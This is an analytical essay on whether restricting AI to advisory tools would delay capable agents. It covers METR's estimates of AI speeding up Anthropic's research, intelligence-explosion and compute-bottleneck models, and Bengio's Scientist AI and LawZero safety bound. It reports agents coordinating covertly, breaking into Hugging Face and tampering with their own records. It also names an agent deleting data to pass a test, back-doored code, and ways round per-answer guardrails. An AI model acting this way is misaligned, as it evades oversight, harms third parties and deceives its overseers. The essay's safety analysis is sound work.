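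Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called that number very uncertain.

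Those two figures imply that AI accounts for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level. The research speed-up compared with having no AI at all would be somewhat higher, since researchers were already using AI between March 2024 and October 2025.

The estimate depends on how METR calculated it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. The benchmarks also favour tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI help is likely to be most effective. METR acknowledged that progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

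Outsiders can't resolve these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but thought publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

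The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the result unsurprising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that Anthropic's estimates had already been rising, from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. But he concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The case for a steady acceleration therefore depends heavily on models that outsiders can't test.

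METR also looked at informal polls of staff. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, a researcher who works 12 times as fast may still have to wait for chips or for a colleague's decision, so the company as a whole would gain much less.

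According to METR, the gains came mainly from AI assisting researchers, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. Most of that acceleration might still not survive a tool-only rule, because an assistant that a person supervises can be an agent. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, running code and carrying out whole tasks.

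### How much would remain without agents?

None of these trials or company reports compares AI research using advisory tools with the same research using agents, though they contain some indirect evidence.

Anthropic's records of its own code are the most suggestive evidence. The number of lines per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, then began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code itself instead of only suggesting code for people to copy. The timing suggests that agents made the difference, but Claude did not exist in the early years, and the models improved at the same time as they gained the ability to run code. Advice can also save time without producing more lines, for example by helping someone find a fault.

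OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff can do as much as a full team without them, agents multiply the value of each person's work by

$$\frac{1}{0.6} \approx 1.67.$$

This is another self-estimate, and a rough guide to how much the researchers think agents add. It does not show what they would use instead. If they imagined falling back on older agents, the loss under a tool-only rule would be larger than this estimate suggests.

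The speed-up from advice alone has to be estimated from the early trials and some arithmetic. Suppose coding takes half the time in a research project. By Amdahl's law, speeding up coding by a factor of 1.27, as in Google's trial, would make the project 1.12 times as fast. If a much better model in a chat window could double coding speed, the project would go 1.33 times as fast. A reasonable guess is therefore that AI research with advisory tools only would go 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as it would without AI. METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.7, so advisory tools alone would preserve less than half of the gain, and perhaps much less.

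Advice could be worth more than this if it also improved the choice of experiments. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude served only as an adviser, reading the record of a research session up to a certain point and suggesting the next step. Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments when the researcher had gone off course and could have made a better decision. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

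The guess also leaves out search programs such as AlphaEvolve. A tool-only rule that allowed them would preserve more of the speed-up, at least for work that a computer can score. In another of Anthropic's tests, for example, Claude rewrites a small training program to make it run faster. Mythos Preview made the program about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Claude ran and timed the code itself, but a fixed program could do that and ask a model for each new version.

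A modified version of METR's pilot could answer the question directly. The pilot varied which model participants received. The modified version would give everyone the same model, let half of them use it as an agent and restrict the other half to a chat window.

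## Does faster research bring agents sooner, and sooner than what?

A trial comparing agents with a chat window would measure the speed-up on one task that lasts a few hours. Building highly capable agents takes years, and much of that time is spent on experiments that even a faster programmer has to wait for. Each gain may also help produce the next one. Even a good forecast of when agents will arrive would not show whether tools had brought them sooner, because that depends on what companies would have done under a different policy.

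### Waiting for experiments

Amdahl's law, which limited what a faster kernel could save in training Gemini, also applies to a research project with several stages. If stage $i$ takes a fraction $p_i$ of the time and AI makes it $s_i$ times as fast, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i/s_i}.$$

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) calculates that if writing hardware designs takes 20% of a project's time, an AI that writes them 20 times as fast would make the whole project only 1.235 times as fast.

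AI research consists roughly of labour, which is reading, thinking, coding and interpreting results, and experiments. An experiment usually means training or running a model to see whether an idea works, and the researcher mostly waits for the chips to finish. If experiments take 40% of the time, even infinitely fast labour makes research only 2.5 times as fast.

Experiments take up a larger share of research time when AI does the labour. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three coding agents carried out whole research projects, and the experiment stage took 67% to 83% of the time. If everything else had taken no time, the projects would have gone only 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. This stage included the agents' attempts to repair their own experiments, so running the chips took less time than these figures. Giving one agent more powerful chips did not improve the average score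 of its papers, which suggests that their quality depended on something other than computing power.

Amdahl's law assumes that the project stays the same and its stages run one after another. In practice, a researcher can write the next program while an experiment runs. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts Amdahl's law with Gustafson's law, which describes people using extra capacity to do more work in the same time. Someone who can code ten times as fast might try ten small variations instead of two, and learn more from each week of waiting. According to the paper, this should help with routine work but not with the novel part of a problem, which one person still has to think through.

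### Could faster research keep getting faster?

Amdahl's law describes a single gain, but researchers can use that gain to build a better AI, which may give them another. Economists often model this kind of process with an equation in which ideas become harder to find. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software and $R$ the research effort. The growth rate of $A$ is then

$$g = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta},$$

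where $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 because researchers partly duplicate one another's work, and $\beta$ is positive because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If research effort stays fixed, growth slows down. Companies have avoided this so far by adding researchers and chips.

If AI did all the research, effort would grow by itself. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so $R$ rises in proportion to $A$ and the growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress then accelerates whenever

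$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1.$$

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this ratio by comparing how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. They judged that the efficiency of language models had doubled about every six months, probably outpacing the growth in researchers. They concluded that $r$ is probably above 1, and that the first AI able to do all of AI research might set off a "software intelligence explosion", in which it produces far better successors within months, even without more chips.

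Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If $r$ stayed in that range and there were no other obstacles, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about 18 months of full automation. Chan and colleagues, who include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, stress that this rests on limited data. They also list possible obstacles besides diminishing returns, such as tasks that are hard to automate and training runs that take three months or more.

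These estimates assume full automation, but advisory tools by definition leave some of the work to people. If tools can multiply research effort by at most some fixed number, $R$ has a ceiling, and $A^{-\beta}$ eventually lowers the growth rate again. By this equation, a tool-only rule that kept people involved at every step would allow faster progress but not an explosion, unless companies kept adding people and chips. This may be the best theoretical argument that a tool-only rule would give people more time, though a rule that allowed search programs like AlphaEvolve would leave people less to do, which would raise the ceiling.

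The maximum speedup from automating part of research may be higher than Amdahl's law implies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as many tasks that can partly substitute for one another, with people moving to the remaining tasks as AI takes over some of them. With the degree of substitution he assumes, automating half the tasks could make research almost six times as fast if the automated labour were unlimited, whereas Amdahl's law would allow only a doubling.

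Tadepalli finds that an explosion requires AI to take over new tasks quickly and to quickly reduce the computing power it needs for the tasks it already does. The remaining human work holds research back if AI doesn't take over new tasks, and a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more work if the computing power needed per task doesn't fall. He estimates a return of 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for reducing computing power, and both need to exceed 1. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and an explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. His model deliberately leaves out the chips that experiments need, which other researchers think are the main obstacle.

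### The dispute over computing power

A sceptic can accept that AI will supply almost unlimited labour and still doubt that research will go much faster, because somebody has to test the ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from the organisation that published Eth and Davidson's report, expresses this doubt with a standard formula. If $K$ is the computing power available for experiments and $L$ is the amount of thinking, both set to 1 today, then the pace of progress is

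$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

When $\rho$ is negative, a shortage of either input limits output. If $K$ stays at 1 and $L$ grows without limit, $Y$ never exceeds $2^{-1/\rho}$. With $\rho=-3$, this formula capped app developers' output at 26% above its old level. Epoch AI, a research group, took a $\rho$ of about −0.4 from studies of American manufacturing, which would limit AI progress to about six times its current pace. With $\rho=-0.2$, the limit is 32 times.

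Forethought argues that factories are a poor guide because the studies cover cases where the ratio of workers to machines changed about twofold, whereas automated researchers could multiply the supply of thinking by thousands. Better algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. Forethought expects $\rho$ to lie between −0.2 and 0, in which case computing power would matter little at first and a great deal later. It estimates a 10% to 40% chance of an extreme explosion, equivalent to 100,000 times as much training compute in under a year with no new hardware.

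Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how well research labour and computing can replace each other. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by using far more computing per researcher, one can probably replace the other. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, where anything above 1 means that abundant labour can make up for scarce computing.

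Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of computing power. Experiments close to the size of the best models cost more as those models grow, and their price has risen faster than wages. On this measure the elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require improvements to become easier to find as software gets better. They think this is implausible, partly because, if it were true, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

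Their data are not enough to show which of the two results is right. They had 27 observations from four companies, and they assumed that research always used a third as much computing power as training the finished models. But Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but so large a gap makes it hard to trust that it did.

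Forethought has a good reply to the pessimistic result. Companies can run fewer experiments close to the size of their largest models than they could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If those experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and it hasn't. Researchers may be able to learn enough from smaller experiments.

If experiments are the main constraint on AI research, tools will not bring agentic AI much sooner, but banning research agents will not delay it much either. If thinking can replace experiments, tools will speed up research more, and research agents will probably speed it up far more than tools.

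### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid having to predict full automation. They ask whether AI already improves research enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{return to research} \times \frac{\text{rise in research effort}}{\text{rise in capability}} \times \frac{\text{rise in capability}}{\text{rise in efficiency}} > 1.$$

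They set the first quantity at about 1, since the efficiency of algorithms and the resources for research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Past data suggest that the third quantity is about 6.5 on this scale. The condition therefore holds if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive, since $1 \times 0.15 \times 6.5$ is about 1.

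Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later estimated a fourfold gain. That is about 9% per point, compounded, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably an overestimate. So they conclude that progress is not yet self-sustaining. But they also think the gain per point is rising, so progress could become self-sustaining in the near future.

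METR, where two of the economists work, calls this calibration "very loose" and says it cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration (METR 2026). The calculation also mixes advisory with agentic use. Advisory tools alone would presumably give less than 9% per point and fall further short of the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way acceleration could fade. If software has two parts and AI improves only one, the other ends up using most of the computing time. Some parts have natural limits. For example, a kernel that is already 50% efficient can at most double its speed. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks those within reach, and after that the harvest depends on people or a taller robot. Search programs built around tools are especially likely to follow this pattern,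 because they work best where a computer can check the answer.

### An invented example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the highly capable agents a tool-only rule is meant to prevent are ten years of unassisted research away. Labour takes 60% of that time and experiments take 40%.

Tools that double the speed of labour cut the ten years to

$$\frac{6}{2} + 4 = 7.0 \text{ years}.$$

Now suppose companies use today's kind of agents for research. These agents make labour ten times as fast and, by writing better code and stopping bad runs early, make experiments 1.5 times as fast:

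$$\frac{6}{10} + \frac{4}{1.5} \approx 3.3 \text{ years}.$$

Research with tools therefore goes about 1.43 times as fast as unassisted research, and research with agents about 3.06 times as fast.

Next, suppose a tool-only rule lasts six years and then fails. By then, companies using tools have done as much research as they would have done in $6 \times 1.43 \approx 8.6$ years without AI, which leaves 1.4 years' worth. They switch to research agents and finish in about half a year, so highly capable agents arrive at about 6.5 years. If researchers had instead worked without AI for those six years, four years' worth would remain. Research agents would finish it in 1.3 years, so highly capable agents would arrive at about 7.3 years.

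Both cases assume that all research during the six years brings agents closer. Under a tool-only rule, some of it might not, because researchers would spend more time on question-answering and less on training environments. If only half of the research done under the rule brings agents closer, 5.7 years' worth of work remains when the rule fails, and agents arrive after about 7.9 years.

| What happens | Highly capable agents arrive | Time left after the rule fails |
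|---|---|---|
| Research agents from the start, no rule | 3.3 years | No rule |
| Tools for six years, then research agents | 6.5 years | 0.5 years |
| No AI help for six years, then research agents | 7.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Tools for six years, with half the research counting | 7.9 years | 1.9 years |
| No relevant research for six years, then research agents | 9.3 years | 3.3 years |

The last row is a complete halt, which is much harder to achieve than a ban on AI help.

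### Sooner than what?

In this example, the objection to tools is correct if the alternative is to do without AI or stop the research, but wrong if the alternative is to build agents directly and use them for research, as companies do now. Compared with that, six years of tools delay highly capable agents by more than three years.

People who argue about tools often don't say what they are comparing them with. A supporter who expects companies to build agents anyway sees a delay, while a critic who hopes for a halt sees an acceleration, even if they agree about every number in the table. The useful comparison is with what governments and companies would do without a tool-only rule. Unrestricted development is currently more realistic than a halt, since the leading companies already use agents for much of their research. A critic who thinks a halt is achievable has a stronger case.

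The timing also depends on the share of tool-era research that contributes to agents. Tools bring agents sooner than unassisted research does only if the speed-up multiplied by that share is greater than 1. The break-even share is 70% at a speed-up of 1.43, and 83% at 1.2, which is in the middle of the range that trials of advisory tools suggest. A rule that steered enough work away from agents could therefore delay them even compared with research that used no AI. However, companies would still be improving their models, and the model inside an agent matters most on hard tasks, so a share as low as half may be too optimistic.

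The example probably exaggerates the effect of both kinds of AI. With a speed-up of 1.2 for tools and 1.7 for agents, which is METR's rough estimate for Anthropic, highly capable agents arrive after 5.9 years with no rule. If a rule allows tools for six years and then fails, they arrive after 7.6 years. The rule's delay shrinks to less than two years, but the time between its failure and the agents' arrival grows from half a year to more than a year and a half.

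The example also leaves out factors that would shorten the time after a failure. It assumes that research agents work at a constant speed, but if Eth and Davidson are right, the agents would speed up as they improved themselves. Chips would also keep improving while the rule was in force. According to Genewein and colleagues, better hardware has multiplied computing power per dollar by about 1.5 each year, and investment has multiplied by about 2.5. If both trends lasted six years, the largest training runs could use nearly 2,800 times as much computing power when the rule failed. That would happen even if researchers had used no AI, as long as companies kept buying chips.

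Revenue from tools could help pay for those chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, and companies spend it on computing power and data. So a tool that is never used in AI research, such as one that advises doctors, might still bring agents sooner. Unrestricted agents would presumably earn more than tools, so this loop strengthens the objection mainly when the alternative to tools is a halt.

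If agents arrive soon after a rule fails, that matters because some preparations cannot go faster. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but people would still have to manufacture the vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. But governments would have six years to prepare before the rule failed, so the half-year that follows is dangerously short only if they spend those six years assuming that the rule will hold.

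### The overhang argument

The 2024 LessWrong post *LLMs as a Planning Overhang* gives the most direct argument that tools could make the eventual arrival of agents more dangerous. It starts from the fact that people once expected the first agents to be weak. They would plan badly and have about as much influence as an ordinary person, and society would have time to notice problems before later agents became more capable.

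Language models became good at planning and forecasting before anyone had built an agent that competently pursued its own goals. The first such agent could therefore get plans and forecasts from a language model, which would make it far more capable from the start. The post calls today's harmless planners an "accelerant" for later agents and compares the situation to a hardware overhang, in which chips pile up before anyone knows how to use them well.

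In the invented example, the overhang is the 8.6 years' worth of research that companies finish while the rule is in force. If the rule lasted seven years, they would have finished all the research, and highly capable agents could arrive almost as soon as the rule failed. The overhang grows larger the better the rule works and the longer it lasts.

The post suggests speeding up research on agents and slowing down the tools that plan and forecast, so that weak agents arrive before those tools become very good. Its reasoning is that people will probably build agents even if agents are restricted and tools promoted, because machine-learning researchers love making things.

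One commenter replied that nobody can open a path to dangerous AI and expect everyone else to stop when they do, so researchers should favour work that helps even if many other people are hasty. The post's author answered that speeding up agents relative to planners might be that kind of work. This is a real possibility, but it has a large drawback. In the invented example, unrestricted development gives people experience with weaker agents, but it brings highly capable ones more than three years sooner than a six-year rule would.

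It would also be difficult to speed up language models and agents separately. The post imagines an agent consulting a separate language model, but companies have since built their agents from the language models themselves, so a model that plans better also makes a better agent once someone runs it in a loop. The nearest equivalent of the post's policy would be to stop improving the underlying models and work only on scaffolds and training environments. This would give people experience with agents while limiting how capable those agents could become.

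Another commenter thought the post's approach would waste a stroke of luck, because powerful AI without goals is the best outcome anyone could have hoped for. To this commenter, the obvious policy was to ban agents that maximise a goal and meet the demand with language models in scaffolds. The commenter compared this to cloning, which scientists would love to do and society has largely prevented. But an agent can earn money as soon as it works, so companies have a much stronger reason to build one than anyone has to clone a person. Language models in scaffolds are also agents by the usual definition, though less dangerous ones, so the commenter's proposal would allow some of the experience that the post argued for.

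That experience has been informative. Chan and colleagues recount how about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately on security tests, coordinated over an improvised message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own records. These agents were capable enough to do harm, but people could still investigate what they had done. If a tool-only rule had prevented companies from building them, nobody would have learned that agents could behave this way until the rule failed, and by then agents might be much more capable.

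## Does the Scientist AI proposal answer the objection?

Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI partly so that people could study the dangers of agents without building them first. For example, people could ask it whether an agent far more capable than any human could ever be safe.

The Scientist AI plan could fail because the system turns out to have aims of its own, or because people use its honest answers to build dangerous agents. Bengio and his co-authors have concentrated on the first risk, but the objection to tools is about the second.

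### Theories, probabilities and experiments

Scientist AI would have two main parts. One is a world model, which takes in observations and proposes theories that could explain them, in the form of statements about causes and effects. It keeps many theories in play and gives each a weight. If $D$ is the data and $\ell(T)$ is the number of bits it takes to write down theory $T$, the weight is

$$P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-\ell(T)}\, P(D \mid T).$$

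A theory gains weight by fitting the data and loses half its weight for every extra bit of length. Bengio and colleagues think this makes a hidden agent less likely to emerge. A theory that also contained instructions for pursuing a goal would be longer, and ten extra bits would divide its weight by 1,024.

The other part is the inference machine, a neural network that answers questions. It takes a question $X$ and a possible answer $Y$, and estimates the probability that $Y$ is true by averaging over the theories:

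$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid X, D)\, P(Y \mid X, T).$$

Suppose a company's training run collapses halfway through, and the world model finds two equally good explanations, a learning rate that was too high or a corrupted file in the data. An engineer asks whether the run would finish with a lower learning rate. If the chance is 90% under the learning-rate theory and 10% under the file theory, the answer is 50%, which shows the engineer that the system is uncertain.

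She can use the same numbers to choose an experiment. An experiment's information gain is how much its result should reduce uncertainty about the theories. Repeating the run with a lower learning rate would gain about 0.53 bits, where a full bit would settle which theory is right. Repeating the run unchanged would gain nothing if both theories predict that it would collapse again.

Researchers can't list every possible experiment, so Bengio and colleagues would train another network to propose them, favouring those with a higher information gain. This network could learn from simulated cases. The system would pick an experiment and a theory, then work out what result to expect if the theory were true. People would then run the real experiments, or simulate them, and add the results to the data.

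The system would keep no memory between queries, so people would have to include any earlier results in the question. Its answers could still affect the world. For instance, a forecast that a candidate will win an election might persuade people to vote for her. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking instead what would happen in an imagined world where nobody sees the answer.

### What it would be for

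Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for Scientist AI. Scientists could use it to speed up research in areas such as medicine. Developers could use it as a guardrail that checks an AI's proposed actions or answers before they take effect. AI researchers could use it to build smarter systems more safely.

The guardrail would work by estimating risk. Suppose the hotel's coding agent is about to delete some old booking records to make a test pass, and its owner has told it not to damage customer data. Because the records might be duplicates, it's unclear whether the instruction forbids this. The guardrail would consider several reasonable readings of the instruction, estimate the probability that the deletion breaks at least one of them, and block it if that probability were too high. Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so that the AI can't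 easily evade it. In the short term, they would build it by adapting an existing language model. They would train the full Scientist AI from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people may also have learned to imitate their goals.

The third use bears most directly on the objection. Bengio and colleagues want help working out whether anyone can design a reliably safe superintelligent agent and, if so, how. They also ask whether researchers could have strong assurances at each step or would have to take some steps without them.

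Proponents of Scientist AI would rather not put questions about building agentic AI to an agent whose goals nobody can verify. Such an agent might mislead researchers into building a system that served the agent's goals, perhaps by proposing code with a back door, a hidden weakness that someone can exploit later. An engineer might miss a back door in thousands of lines of training code. Scientist AI would have no stake in the result, so she could ask it how likely the code is to contain a back door and have some reason to believe the answer.

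Recent events make this argument stronger. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) discusses incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which are good reasons not to trust agents with safety research. However, these incidents involve real agents, while Scientist AI exists mainly as a design, so they are not evidence that it would be trustworthy.

Bengio and colleagues fear superintelligent agents, but they want to know how to build a safe one because people may need it to defend themselves against an unsafe one. They think laws and treaties can make hostile actors less likely to turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent, but can't rule this out.

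They therefore accept much of the objection, and even suggest that a Scientist AI turned into an agent and surrounded with guardrails would be a good starting point for a safer general agent. Critics are right that the proposal leads to agents. The proposal's supporters hope people will learn how to build a safe agent before anyone builds an unsafe one, which depends on whether tools can speed up safety research in time.

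### LawZero's safety argument

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). The article said researchers were still building the honest AI. LawZero's most detailed case for the design so far, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), is theoretical and reports no experiments. It argues that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous version of the Predictor, the system that answers questions.

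The proposal begins with the training data. Most text would be labelled as a record of what somebody said, which may be false. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat would become a statement that a certain society made this claim in a certain year. The Predictor would then have to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This is meant to teach it to explain what people say instead of imitating it. The proposal specifies what the labelling must achieve, but doesn't include a finished method for doing it.

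The Scientist AI proposal also calls for training that ignores what happens after anyone uses the answers, a property called consequence invariance. The hotel's pricing tool described an agent as "overnight pricing software" because it scored its answers by their effect on the owner. Consequence-invariant training would never reward an answer for its effect on the person who reads it. It could penalize the Predictor for forecasting the future badly, but not for helping to bring about a future that somebody dislikes.

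Their formal definition relies on swapping equally likely futures. Let $\sigma$ be any relabelling that leaves the past, and the starting probability of every event, unchanged. Swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss is one example. If $Q$ is a Predictor, $\sigma Q$ is the same Predictor with the futures swapped, and $J$ is the training score, then

$$J(\sigma Q) = J(Q).$$

If training preferred one of these Predictors to the other, it would have to be because it favoured one future over another.

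Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the Predictor's published forecast affects which way it goes. Swapping up and down produces an equally likely set of futures. A fully consequence-invariant Predictor therefore can't push the number towards 5 from both sides, because by symmetry it would also have to push it towards −5. It could still push the number towards 0, which the swap leaves unchanged, so the definition doesn't rule out all steering. They require the training process to have this symmetry, but not each Predictor along the way, because a half-trained Predictor will break it through ordinary mistakes.

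### The safety bound

Even if training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm, it might produce a harmful one by accident. Bengio and colleagues try to limit the probability of that. They start with a particular harm, such as the system escaping human oversight, and compare its log-odds with and without the Predictor's answers. (An event with probability $p$ has log-odds of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.) A Predictor is dangerous if using it, with the guardrail on, raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a set amount. They prove that, at any point in training,

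$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest proportion of dangerous Predictors in any group when untrained, randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how well they score. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply that proportion. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

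The Scientist AI proposal argues that $R_{\text{shell}}$ should be tiny because a serious harm would take many mistakes that all point the same way. Its example is a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to approve 100 harmful replies for each of them, or 10,000 in total. If only one Predictor in a hundred would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the proportion of Predictors that would make all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

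Bengio and colleagues say that this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. Real mistakes often share a cause. Training could easily produce a Predictor that misunderstands one kind of emotional manipulation, and it might approve all 10,000 replies for that reason. In their appendix, they acknowledge a related weakness, that the argument could fail if the harmful errors lie in directions where the Predictor can change a great deal without affecting its score.

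The proof is short, and most of the difficulty is in the assumptions. One assumption is that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small. The argument is that training doesn't reward harm, so it shouldn't favor the rare dangerous Predictors. That seems plausible, but nobody can calculate $C_{\text{bad}}$ or $R_{\text{shell}}$ directly. Researchers could disprove a claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by finding many of them, but failing to find any would not prove it.

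Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody has chosen the data or the starting probabilities to steer the outcome, and that the ideal Predictor, with perfectly calculated probabilities, would be safe to use behind the guardrail. The second assumption needs checking for each harm and each way of using the system.

If the Predictor did approach this ideal as its computing power increased, its safety in the limit would follow without any assumption about $C_{\text{bad}}$. This argument is simpler, but it doesn't cover a Predictor that developers use before it gets close to the ideal.

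### Where the actions happen

The Predictor only estimates probabilities, and separate code, which LawZero calls the Scaffold, decides what to do with them. The Scaffold can call the Predictor, use other software and choose which answers to release. Before the Scaffold releases an answer, a Predictor acting as the guardrail compares the log-odds of a chosen harm if the answer is released with the log-odds if it isn't. If the difference reaches a set threshold, the user gets no answer.

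This arrangement is easier to audit than a single model trained to act, because an auditor can read the rules in the Scaffold but can't simply read a goal in a neural network's weights. The Scaffold may also call an untrusted agent and have the guardrail check the agent's proposals. Bengio and colleagues note that the system as a whole may then be an agent even though the Predictor isn't.

The Scientist AI proposal's guarantee covers only the Predictor. The proposal excludes people who deliberately put an honest Predictor to harmful use, and leaves the safety of agents that people build around the Predictor for future work.

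| Source of harm | Does the bound apply? | What would have to deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces a Predictor that steers towards harm | Yes, if the assumptions hold | Training that ignores consequences |
| The Predictor makes honest mistakes because it lacks data or computing power | No | Cautious thresholds and refusals to answer |
| A user wants help with a weapon | No | Guardrails, security and law |
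| Someone makes the Predictor part of an agent | No | Guardrails and audits of the Scaffold |
| Someone follows its advice to train a separate agent | No | Law, and a guardrail that treats this as a harm |

The last row is the objection to tools. Suppose a company building a coding agent has written five reward functions. It asks the Predictor how likely an agent trained with each one is to pass a set of new tasks. The Predictor gives honest, accurate answers, and the company trains its agent with the best function. Even if all the assumptions behind the bound held, the company would still have its agent sooner, and a more accurate Predictor would help it more.

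LawZero could define the harm as "someone builds a dangerous agent" and have the guardrail check for it, but checking each answer separately might miss the harm. Suppose the guardrail withholds any answer that raises the log-odds of this harm by 0.01 or more, and each answer to a company raises them by 0.001. Every answer passes, but if the effects add up, 5,000 answers raise the log-odds by 5, which raises a probability of 1% to about 60%.

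Bengio and colleagues recognise that many answers, each acceptable on its own, could together pose an unacceptable risk. They suggest giving the system a total risk budget and counting each answer against it. That would limit the damage, but it would also limit the research the system was built for. People studying how to make agents safe and people who just want a better agent both need to know how training shapes an agent's goals, so a guardrail strict enough to stop one group would often stop the other.

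### How far is it to an agent?

Critics tend to agree that Scientist AI would be safer than an agent and could provide many of the benefits people want from advanced AI. But they worry that it would be easy to turn into an agent, perhaps just by putting it at the centre of a program like AutoGPT.

LawZero's paper gives the objection some support. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor would keep all of a language model's basic ability to predict text, because a user could ask it how likely each possible next word in a text is, choose one, add it to the text and ask again. The result would be much like an ordinary language model, which programmers already know how to turn into an agent.

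They make this point to show that the safer design needn't be less capable, but they haven't tested the claim. If they are right, though, anyone with a copy of the Predictor also has something close to a base model. Like early language models, it would probably be a poor agent until its new owner trained it to act.

Defenders can point to guardrails, restricted access and governance. A guardrail should work fairly well against customers who reach the system through its operator's website, because the operator can refuse to answer and look for patterns across many questions. It would do nothing against someone who had stolen the weights, and an operator who wanted an agent could switch the guardrail off.

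Guardrails also help with agents that other people build. If Scientist AI sped up the arrival of agents but also gave their developers a trustworthy way to check each action, the extra speed might be worth it. But the developers would have to use it, and the most worrying ones probably wouldn't do so voluntarily.

Restricting access could slow the spread of agents more directly, but speeding up science means giving the system to many scientists. Bengio and colleagues suggest a partial solution, though they offer it mainly as a safe way of doing research. A general Scientist AI could be used to train narrow ones, each limited to one area of science. A cancer laboratory would get a system that covered proteins but not reward functions, so its staff couldn't use it to build a better agent. The operator could then keep the general system for a small group of researchers.

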